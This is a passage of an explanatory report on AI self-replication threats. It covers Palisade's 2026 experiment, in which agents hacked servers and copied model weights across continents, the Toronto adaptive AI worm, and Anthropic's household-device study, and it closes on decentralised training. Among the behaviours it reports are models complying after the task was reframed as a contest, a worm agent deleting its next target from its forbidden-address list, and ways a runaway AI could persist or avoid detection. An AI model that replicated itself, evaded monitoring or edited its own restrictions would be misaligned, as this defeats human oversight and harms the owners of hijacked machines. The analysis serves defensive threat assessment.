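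One copy had survived in West Africa because a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* follows a journalist's better-known reconstruction, which puts the server in Ghana, but Banks said in 2025 that it was in Lagos, Nigeria, where the power had been out for 48 hours. A local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet flew him and the drive out. Banks estimated that this saved up to four weeks.

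Maersk took nine days to restore Active Directory and three months to get fully back online, even with 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM. It first planned to send the new software to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them. Maersk then sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to those companies' local offices, where staff copied it to USB sticks.

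This copy survived because its server had lost power before anyone knew of an attack, whereas thousands of kilometres of distance had protected none of the others. Maersk disconnected its network only after the infection, and doing so took hours, so it couldn't have the same effect. A company can't operate with its servers switched off, but it can keep one recent copy of its most important data on a disk that isn't connected to any network. Offline storage could also preserve a runaway AI, since a copy of its weights on an unplugged drive would survive any clean-up of the network.

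### 404 bytes and 119 gigabytes

Slammer's speed depended on its small size. The average infected machine sent out roughly 13 megabits per second, enough for 4,000 copies of the worm every second. The 119 GB model that AI agents copied from server to server in a study by Air and colleagues is about 295 million times as large as the worm, so sending one copy at that rate would take more than 20 hours.

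Links have become faster since 2003. If every machine had a 1-gigabit link and had to receive the whole file before passing it on, the number of copies could double every 16 minutes at best. This is more than 100 times slower than Slammer but faster than Code Red, so file size alone doesn't rule out a worldwide outbreak within a day.

The number of suitable machines would limit it much more. Code Red mostly infected home and office computers, and few of their present-day equivalents could run a 119 GB model at a useful speed. In the model of the worm's spread, N would be far smaller, and a worm that searched at random would also spread more slowly, because β depends on N. A worm driven by a language model could instead leave the model on one powerful machine and send out only a small program that contacts it for instructions. The program could travel almost as easily as Code Red did, but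 it would stop receiving instructions as soon as somebody disconnected that machine.

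## Palisade's 2026 experiment: a model copies itself across three continents

A worm that copies its whole model to every new machine doesn't depend on any single machine, but it has to transfer a very large file each time. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published what it believes is the first demonstration of a model breaking into computers and copying itself onto them. In the study, by Air and colleagues, one model spread from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

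### Earlier tests left out the break-in

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested only the copying in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 models to simple agent software and told each agent to create a running copy of itself in a second container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. The prompt included the credentials for obtaining that container. A trial succeeded only if the new copy ran independently of the original and answered a greeting.

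Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the two best succeeded seven times. One of the eleven used a model with about 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer. Both containers were on the same physical server, so no data had to cross a long-distance network. Even so, Pan and colleagues set their time limits mainly by how long the files took to copy. They allowed two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the others.

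RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute released in the same year, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing them on new hardware, and staying in operation. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench scores each ability separately, and a model that is good at all four can still fail to replicate. If each of four steps works 80% of the time, all four work in a row only 41% of the time.

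### The task and its eight milestones

Each of Palisade's agents started on one machine with a single prompt and had to complete the whole task in one run. The prompt told it to break into a server running a web application, collect the login details stored there, and install a working copy of a model and its agent software. Each application had one security flaw, which the agent had to discover for itself.

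Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Agents using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models couldn't access those models' weights, which are on the companies' servers, so they installed a different model, the 119 GB Qwen3.5-122B.

Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. The table shows how many runs reached each one, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

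| Milestone | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| 1. Found the web application | 45 | 48 | 36 | 35 |
| 2. Obtained login details | 34 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| 3. Logged in to the server | 31 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| 4. Confirmed full control of it | 30 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| 5. Found the model files to copy | 12 | 27 | 34 | 35 |
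| 6. Copied the weights | 9 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
| 7. Started the model on the server | 9 | 16 | 12 | 34 |
| 8. New copy answered requests | 9 | 16 | 12 | 29 |
| Success rate | 19% | 33% | 33% | 81% |

Refusals greatly lowered some of these rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs. But refusals are a poor safeguard. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get them to comply. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further so that it stops refusing.

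News coverage emphasised that Claude's success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in less than a year. The milestones suggest that hacking contributed very little to this rise and that nearly all of it came from the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, however, reports that Palisade links the rise to progress in both hacking and coding.

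Copying the weights was one of the steps that improved most. Opus 4 found the model files in 35 runs but copied the weights in only eight, whereas Opus 4.6 copied them in all 35. The file was the same size for both models, so Opus 4 failed because it handled large transfers poorly.

Every agent in the study was following instructions, so the results show whether models can replicate, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A person who wants to release a self-replicating system can instruct a model to copy itself, as in the study.

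### Canada to India in 2 hours 41 minutes

For most of the study, the attacker and target were containers on one server. To test replication over real distances, the team rented four virtual machines from three cloud companies. Each machine had one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The team started Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, on the machine in Canada and gave it a single prompt.

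The agent broke into the machine in the United States, copied its weights and software there, and started the new copy with the same prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw. The prompt never needed changing because the team had set up the same target name on every machine to lead to the next machine's address. The three hops took 161 minutes, an average of 54 each. The team ended the experiment with the copy in India running and able to continue.

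According to The Decoder, Palisade found that crossing a border was as easy for the agent as moving between machines in the same region. Borders could have slowed only someone trying to shut the copies down, but Palisade had rented all four machines itself.

Air and colleagues don't report how many chains they started before one succeeded, but their container tests suggest that most would fail. In those tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first hop, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If the hops were independent, only about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three. The smaller model did better, succeeding on the first target in 33% of runs, and at that rate it would complete three hops in a row about once in 27 attempts. Outside a test, however, an agent that failed could often try again, so a low success rate would slow it down but not necessarily stop it.

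### How much of each hop was copying?

Air and colleagues also don't report the size of the 27-billion-parameter file, the speed of the links or the time each step took. It is still possible to estimate the transfer time, because

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Models commonly use two bytes per parameter, so the file would be 54 GB. Compressed versions often use one byte, so it would be 27 GB. (The larger Qwen takes up 119 GB for 122 billion parameters, or about one byte each.) Either version fits in the memory of the GPUs Palisade rented. The percentages below are shares of the average 54-minute hop.

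| Average transfer speed | 27 GB file | 54 GB file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 36 minutes (67%) | 72 minutes (longer than the hop) |
| 250 megabits per second | 14 minutes (27%) | 29 minutes (54%) |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 minutes (7%) | 7 minutes (13%) |
| 10 gigabits per second | 22 seconds (under 1%) | 43 seconds (1%) |

If the file was 54 GB, the transfers must have averaged at least 134 megabits per second to fit within the run's 161 minutes. Rented GPU servers often have links of a gigabit or more. At that speed, each copy would have taken four to seven minutes, leaving 47 to 50 minutes per hop for finding the flaw, breaking in, installing software, loading the weights into the GPU and fixing errors. Distance may have slowed the transfer from Finland to India.

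Latency mattered even less. A thousand sequential commands, each with a 200-millisecond round trip, would have added just over three minutes of waiting to a hop. Speeding up the agent would shorten a hop far more than improving the network connection.

For larger models, copying the weights would become the slowest part of each hop, limited by bandwidth. A terabyte of weights takes 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit per second, more than twice as long as the average hop in Palisade's chain took in total. This is one reason to cap the amount of data that can leave an AI company's network.

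### Three hops are not an outbreak

Each machine in the chain attacked only one other, so the number of copies grew by one at a time, from one to four. The 54 minutes is therefore not a doubling time. Exponential growth would require every copy to keep finding new targets.

Palisade built a public simulator to show what would happen if they did. With an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the study, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, The Decoder reports. The researchers call this an upper limit and not a realistic forecast. The number is what one would expect if every copy made an attempt every 45 minutes and succeeded 81% of the time. Twelve hours contain 16 such rounds, and

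1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,300.

This calculation assumes that every copy is as skilled as Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude installed Qwen in the experiment. If the new copies succeeded only 19% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did, one Claude agent and its descendants would produce about 65 copies in twelve hours, still assuming unlimited targets.

The targets were also unusually easy to attack. They had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. Each application exposed login details for the whole server, which Air and colleagues say real applications rarely do. The prompt named the machine to attack, and every target had a suitable GPU and enough disk space.

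As models get better at hacking, weak defences will matter less, but the need for a suitable GPU will remain.

### Finding a machine that can run the model

Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have GPUs, are reachable over the internet and have flaws that current open-weight models can exploit. Their study didn't test that search. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, with a few million suitable machines among billions of computers. He considers the problem somewhat difficult but doubts it would delay a capable agent for long. Such an agent could, for instance, target software developers who have access to GPU machines.

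Two counts give an idea of how many candidates there are. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of internet scans found 175,000 publicly reachable computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. A core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. Researchers at the security company Oligo counted more than 230,000 exposed servers running Ray, which spreads AI work over many machines, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Many of these computers may lack a powerful GPU, and many may have no flaw that an agent could use.

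The 175,000 machines occupy about one in 24,500 of the internet's older (IPv4) addresses. A program trying random addresses at Code Red's pace of 11 per second would find one about every 37 minutes. If, for illustration, one in a hundred were both powerful enough and open to attack, finding a usable machine would take about 62 hours. The speed of the outbreak would then depend almost entirely on the search, as in the logistic model of worms, because hacking and copying take only 54 minutes.

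Criminals have already shown that the search is feasible. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign in which attackers used a known weakness in Ray to take over AI computing clusters, which they then used to mine cryptocurrency and attack other clusters. A program searching for machines to run a model could find these clusters in the same way, although it would have to compete with the miners.

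The amount of hardware needed depends on the model. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, argues in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently replicate this way because it needs too many resources. Qwen3.6-27B needs one data-centre GPU, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to run on the best consumer graphics cards too. Ladish says Qwen3.6-27B would run on a Mac mini, though slowly.

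An AI with some money might not need to break into anything, because a GPU like the ones Palisade used rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. That supports Chris Rohlf's expectation that an agent could pay for its own computing by doing odd jobs. The scarcity of hackable GPUs would do little to stop such an agent, and the rental company's checks on its customers would matter more.

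### Would anyone notice the transfer?

Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could detect the transfer, along with unusual GPU use and unfamiliar programs, but they doubt that many would do so in time. Their agents moved the files by several methods and set up each copy differently, so there was no single pattern to look for. Large model files and newly started AI servers are also routine in places that work with AI. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, typically needed ten days to detect an intruder.

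*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that this figure has since risen, with a median of 14 days for incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Koreans working undercover in IT jobs. But companies first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Fourteen days would be long enough for about 375 consecutive hops like those in Palisade's chain.

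The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many intruders in Mandiant's cases were trying to hide. A language model that fills a GPU's memory is harder to overlook, especially if the owner's programs stop working. Mandiant's cases probably also leave out many break-ins that an automatic alarm stopped within minutes, since those seldom need outside investigators. Palisade's targets had no monitoring, so the experiment can't show how quickly a real company would have reacted.

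The objection is strongest for an ordinary office network, where a 119 GB transfer would stand out but few computers could run the model anyway. A company that develops AI has the GPUs, and large files are common on its network. Without any hint from the researchers, some of Palisade's agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. On the victim's network, that looks like an engineer installing a new model, and no limit on data leaving the attacking machine would have prevented it.

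## Two AI worm experiments of 2026: when running the model is the slow step

Every machine in Palisade's chain had its own data-centre GPU, which most computers lack. Later in 2026, two research groups looked for ways around that requirement. A group led from the University of Toronto built a worm whose copies on ordinary computers use a model running on a GPU elsewhere. A group at Anthropic spread one small model across a set of cheap television boxes, with no data-centre GPUs. Both approaches would let an AI use far more machines, but running the model then takes much longer than moving data between machines.

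### A worm that plans each break-in

A conventional worm carries fixed instructions for exploiting one or a few flaws, so it can't enter machines without those flaws. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that contains an AI agent. For each new machine, the agent looks for a weakness, proposes a way in, tries it, and changes the plan if it fails.

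The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. In each of 15 runs, the team released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (servers, office computers and small connected devices) and let it run for seven days without human help.

On average, the worm correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is its success rate on machines whose flaw it had identified (23.1 of 31.3). Its success rate across all 33 machines was 70%.

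Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the agent had chosen a suitable method but made mistakes in the code. The worm made up for this by trying again, since a copy on one machine could attack a target that a copy on another had failed to take over. Once it controlled a machine, it installed a working copy 88% of the time.

The test network was easy to attack in other ways. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. Guan and colleagues say they didn't test whether the worm could find the few weak machines on a well-defended network.

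### Where the five days went

Even under these conditions, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of model calls that each target required. A call is one request to the model and its answer. Before each action, one call drafts a plan and another usually checks it against earlier failures. Further calls choose the action, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is making progress. Dividing the work this way helps a small model stay on track but requires many more calls.

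The network can't have added much delay. A request of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, which a 100-megabit-per-second link carries in about 3 milliseconds.

If a target took 500 calls of ten seconds each, an attempt with no errors would last about 83 minutes. The worm spread to half of 33 machines in five days, or one new machine every 7.3 hours, even though several copies were running for most of that time. Failed attempts probably explain much of the difference. The worm was slow because it had to call the model so often, and the model's mistakes added to the number of calls.

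Code Red and Slammer grew exponentially at first, but Guan and colleagues saw roughly linear growth, which then slowed. At one new machine every 7.3 hours, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so going from eight machines to 16 takes more than two days.

Several things could have caused this. Easy targets fall first, which leaves harder ones for later copies. Some machines could be entered only with passwords stored on others, so the worm had to take those others first. Additional copies also had to share a fixed supply of computing power.

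An accident showed how much the worm's pace depended on the difficulty of its targets. In one run, which they left out of their results, Guan and colleagues mistakenly packed a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The worm found the file, shared the passwords among its copies and spread far faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again.

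### Borrowing a GPU

Each copy of the worm is designed to set up its own model on the machine it infects if that machine has a suitable GPU. Otherwise, it sends its prompts to an infected machine that has one and waits for the response. If that machine is overloaded or becomes unreachable, the copy sends the prompts to another.

The 15 main runs simplified this arrangement. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines but had no physical GPUs. Each copy sent its questions to the copy that had created it, which passed them back in the same way until they reached the first machine. That machine forwarded them to a pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. All 15 runs shared the pool, so each run had enough computing power to answer about ten questions at once.

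Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with a single GPU. One GPU in the pool could handle only three to six calls at a time. Later in a run, the spread could look slower than it would in a real attack, because a real worm would gain computing power with each GPU it captured, while the pool stayed the same size.

The team tested separately whether the worm could set up its own model on machines with real GPUs. Given administrator access from the start, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. Installing a copy of the worm that used someone else's model worked in 30 of 32. The extra failures mostly came from installing and configuring the software that runs a model.

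Passing messages through a long chain of machines would add little latency. If seven machines around the world each passed a question on with a round trip of 200 milliseconds, every call would take 1.4 seconds longer. Over 500 calls, that adds up to about 12 minutes, while the worm took 7.3 hours per new machine.

The borrowing changes what the scarcity of GPUs means. In Palisade's experiment, a machine without a suitable GPU was useless to the agent. In the Toronto design such a machine extends the worm's reach, since it may be able to contact computers that the others can't, but it adds no computing power. In the long run,

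new infections per hour ≈ model calls answered per hour ÷ model calls needed per infection.

A worm that infects thousands of office computers but captures only a few GPUs would have thousands of copies queuing for them. It would also be easier to interrupt than Guan and colleagues suggest, because their claim that it has no single point of failure holds only once it has GPUs in several places. A company with no GPUs of its own could stop every copy on its network from getting answers by blocking their outside connections, though the copies would still be there when the connections were restored.

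### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, studied whether an AI could spread without data-centre GPUs by using cheap household devices that few people monitor. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they conclude that small models may be only months away from being able to do this. They expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. But they also expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

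The evidence comes from separate tests of separate abilities.

The team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each to test whether household hardware can run a useful model at all (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*). They split Gemma4-26B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, across the boxes. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second (Saxton 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

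In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. Household devices differ far more than data-centre servers do, and software prepared for one device often won't run on another. The ability to adapt to new hardware most clearly separates an AI replicator from older malware, whose developers have to prepare for each type of device in advance.

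The team then tested the whole process, from finding a device to starting a working copy on it. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they did them all in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could complete the process in simplified tests, as could stronger models. Saxton reports that in one of these tests, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices on a simulated network in four out of five trials. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices had no password protection on the route the model used.

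They estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if their past rate of improvement continues. They also write, in a sentence Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports critics' objections that the experiments were simplified, that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and that the results therefore don't show self-replication. The objection about the controlling model is serious, because any model in the study that could spread reliably was too large to run on the boxes. The forecast depends on small models catching up, which is plausible given how quickly they have improved, but not certain.

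Saxton's own experiment illustrates how unreliable very small models can be. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. Gemma4-26B is 26 times as large, so it would probably do better, but an agent that has to complete hundreds of steps can make very few such errors and still succeed.

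### How slow is 0.39 tokens per second?

At that speed, one token takes 2.56 seconds. The coding agents that Wiedmann and colleagues timed wrote about 180 to 330 times as fast. The larger models in those tests wrote enough text for one typical step in 4.5 seconds. The television boxes would need more than 13 minutes to write the same amount, or about 22 hours for a hundred steps. This fits the estimate, reported by Stanciuc, that a copy would take a day or more.

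Moving the model would be much quicker. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter, though it loses some accuracy. Split across 15 boxes, that is 0.9 GB each. A home connection that can send 20 megabits per second would upload the whole file in 1.4 hours.

Many devices are available, but their combined computing power is small. Stanciuc mentions Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one person's control) that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Anthropic estimates that all of them together would equal about 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU, which works out to about 50,000 devices per GPU.

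Even at $4 an hour each, twice the top price for GPUs like those in Palisade's experiment, forty such GPUs would cost $160 an hour to rent. An AI with some money would therefore have little reason to hijack two million television boxes for their computing power. The advantage of the boxes is that they have two million different owners, most of whom would never notice, whereas a rental company can close an account.

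### Passing every token through every device

Split inference, which runs one model on several devices, is slow for reasons that depend on the devices' hardware and the distance between them.

A language model consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. If no device can hold the whole model, each can hold a few consecutive layers. To produce one token, the first device runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last device picks the token. The next token depends on that one, so the last device must report back to the first before the process can start again. This gives

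time per token ≈ total computing time + number of hops × (latency + data per hop ÷ bandwidth),

where a hop is one transfer between devices, including the one back to the start, and latency is the delay in one direction.

Each hop carries little data, about 8 kilobytes in a model whose layers pass on 4,096 two-byte numbers. On a 100-megabit-per-second home network with 2 milliseconds of latency, one hop takes 2.7 milliseconds and 15 hops take about 40 milliseconds. If Anthropic's boxes worked this way, the network would account for less than 2% of the 2.56 seconds per token, and the boxes' slow processors would account for nearly all the rest.

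Suppose the 15 boxes are in private homes in Virginia, the Netherlands and Singapore. If neighbouring layers stay on the same continent where possible, only three hops per token cross an ocean, taking about 235 milliseconds in total. If each of the other 12 hops takes 10 milliseconds and each home uploads at 20 megabits per second, sending data between the boxes takes 0.4 seconds per token.

| Arrangement | Computing per token | Network per token | Tokens per second |
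|---|---|---|---|
| 15 boxes in one home | 2.52 s | 0.04 s | 0.39 |
| 15 boxes on three continents, neighbouring layers kept close | 2.52 s | 0.40 s | 0.34 |
| 15 boxes, every hop 100 milliseconds long | 2.52 s | 1.55 s | 0.25 |
| Data-centre GPUs on three continents | 0.014 s | 0.235 s | 4 |

Distance slows the boxes only a little because they are already so slow, but it makes the much faster GPUs in the last row about 17 times slower. As household devices become faster, latency will take up a growing share of the total time and limit how much they gain from better chips.

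Another way to split a model is to divide every layer among all the devices, so they work at the same time instead of taking turns. This speeds up the computing, but the devices typically have to exchange results twice in every layer. A model with 40 layers would need 80 exchanges per token. These take a tolerable 0.16 seconds within one home, at 2 milliseconds each, but 8 seconds across continents, at 100 milliseconds each, which makes the method useless over that distance.

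Bandwidth matters more when the model has to read a long text, such as the output of a command. The devices can process many tokens together because the whole text is available from the start, but each device must send 8 kilobytes per token to the next device. For 10,000 tokens, that is 82 MB per hop, which takes 33 seconds to upload at 20 megabits per second. Agents read a lot of text, so this could slow them considerably on home connections.

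Researchers have run split models over the internet for several years. Petals, a system that Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues presented in 2022, let volunteers each run some of a model's layers on their own GPUs. It produced about one token per second with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's boxes ran a model about a seventh of that size at less than half the speed, but they had no GPUs like the Petals volunteers'.

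One token per second is enough for an agent that can work slowly. The harder problem for an AI on stolen household devices may be that people switch them off. If each of 15 devices is on 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 46% of the time. The AI would need spare copies of every layer, and so more devices to do the same small amount of computing.

### Does slow spread give defenders time?

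Both AI worms would spread thousands of times more slowly than Slammer. The Toronto worm took five days to spread from one to half of the 33 machines, which is about four doublings.

To end an outbreak, defenders must remove the average infected machine before it infects another, which gives them the doubling time divided by 0.69.

| Worm | Doubling time | Time to remove the average infected machine |
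|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds as published (5.9 from the logistic model) | 12 seconds (8.5) |
| Code Red | 37 minutes as published (26 from the logistic model) | 54 minutes (37) |
| Toronto worm, average over five days | about 30 hours | about 43 hours |
| Household replicator, if "days" means two | 2 days | 2.9 days |

The value for the Toronto worm is only a rough guide, since its growth wasn't exponential.

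No human could have responded to Slammer in 12 seconds, but people can do a lot in 2.9 days if they know about the infection. The median detection time in Mandiant's cases was 14 days, long enough for a replicator that doubles every two days to grow from one copy to 128. If nobody stopped it and it never ran out of targets, it would reach two million copies in about six weeks.

Whether anyone would notice a worm depends on where it is. Guan and colleagues chose not to teach their worm to hide, and it left traces that ordinary monitoring could detect. They warn that a later worm could use the same reasoning ability to erase such traces. Household devices have no security staff, so detection there would depend largely on internet providers. Stanciuc reports Anthropic's view that providers could detect large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate. A television box, for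 example, receives gigabytes of video every evening but has little reason to send that much data.

That signal would disappear if each infected device downloaded the model from a public website, a possibility Zhou and Freeman mention. The download would then look much like a few hours of video unless the provider checked its source. The websites hosting the models could also respond, but they would have to tell infected devices apart from legitimate users.

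Because the Toronto worm can adapt, its slowness gives defenders less time than it otherwise would. Server owners could protect themselves from Code Red with a single patch, but a patch against the Toronto worm closes one way into a machine and leaves any others open. New flaws also appear while the worm is running. Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up the published descriptions, and it took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Outside the laboratory, attackers had exploited one of the three flaws within ten hours of its publication.

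Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reports that not all experts see a reason to panic. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, similarly calls the threat less novel than it seems. Much of the defence is familiar. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others, and checking every access request, including those from inside the network. These measures work whichever flaw the worm uses. They also make the worm's slowness more useful to defenders, because each barrier forces it to make more attempts, and each attempt takes many calls to the model.

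Rules stored on an infected machine are much less reliable. The Toronto worm's code listed addresses it was forbidden to attack, and the agent several times removed its next target from the list. It got no further because the computers hosting the virtual machines enforced a separate barrier that the agent couldn't change.

A worm that spreads slowly can still do a lot of damage. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to an estimate that Guan and colleagues cite, because it destroyed systems that companies needed. A worm that took weeks to enter the same companies could do as much harm if it stayed hidden until it had entered them all. It could also choose its targets, which Slammer couldn't.

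The extra time is unlikely to last. Guan and colleagues expect the spread to speed up as hardware and models improve. Better models would answer faster and need fewer attempts. If running the model takes nearly all the time and becomes ten times faster, a doubling time of two days would shrink to about five hours, and defenders would have seven hours to find and disconnect the average infected device.

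## Decoupled DiLoCo: training one model in distant data centres

The AI worms of 2026 used models that companies had already trained and published. An AI that could train models on scattered hardware wouldn't depend on such releases, and it might be able to make itself more capable. Training a model on scattered hardware is harder than running one there because the machines have to exchange far more data.

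*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two forms of long-distance training, one in which a large company links its own data centres and one in which many independent participants pool their computers over the internet. A runaway AI on rented or stolen machines would be closer to the second case, since it could hardly arrange fast private links between them in advance.

### Why training exchanges data at every step

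During training, software feeds the model a batch of text, often several million tokens, and compares the model's predictions with the real text. It then computes a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how changing each weight would affect the error. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly. That completes one step, and the next batch goes through the adjusted model.

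Sites that train a model together usually each hold a full copy and process different parts of the batch. They average their gradients before updating the weights to keep their copies identical. The gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so at every step two sites must each send the other as much data as a full copy of the model.

A model with 12 billion parameters produces 24 GB of gradients per step, at two bytes per number. By a common rule of thumb, it needs 20 training tokens per parameter, or 240 billion in total, which makes 60,000 steps with batches of 4 million tokens. A hundred data-centre GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second could do the arithmetic in about five days, but sending the gradients over a 1-gigabit link would take 133 days. A 200-millisecond round trip at every step would add only 3.3 hours over the whole run.

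Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training it this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets each site take many training steps alone before the sites compare results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe the procedure, which repeats in rounds:

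1. All M sites start the round with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains on its own data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer, called the inner optimizer. Site m ends with the weights θₘ.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result, Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ, is its outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average to compute the weights for the next round.

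If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from the old weights, the result would be the average of all the sites' weights. Models turn out better with Nesterov momentum, which also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Here v is a running total of past changes, μ sets how much of it carries over, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average outer gradient is 0.08, and plain averaging would give 0.92. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.7 and no earlier rounds, the formula gives 0.894, a larger change than at either site.

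Traffic falls by a factor of H because the sites exchange data only once per round. They can reduce it further by sending each number with four bits instead of 16. For the 12-billion-parameter model on two sites, the total sending time becomes:

| Link speed | Every step, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 16 bits | Every 100 steps, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second | 6 years | 22 days | 5.6 days |
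| 1 gigabit per second | 133 days | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| 5 gigabits per second | 27 days | 6.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

Training this way loses some quality because the copies of the model drift apart while they train alone. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo could run up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. Adding sites reduces quality further. Going from one site to eight is about equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and a rough extrapolation suggests that training across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing for the same result.

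Plain DiLoCo also leaves the link idle for most of a round and then sends everything at once, while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the sites exchange one fragment at every step. For the 12-billion-parameter model, a fragment averages 1 GB at 16 bits or 250 MB at 4 bits. The sites keep training while the fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later.

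A remaining weakness is that every site has to take part in every exchange. Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that the slowest link limits DiLoCo's speed and that a single failed link can abort the whole exchange.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training without waiting for everyone

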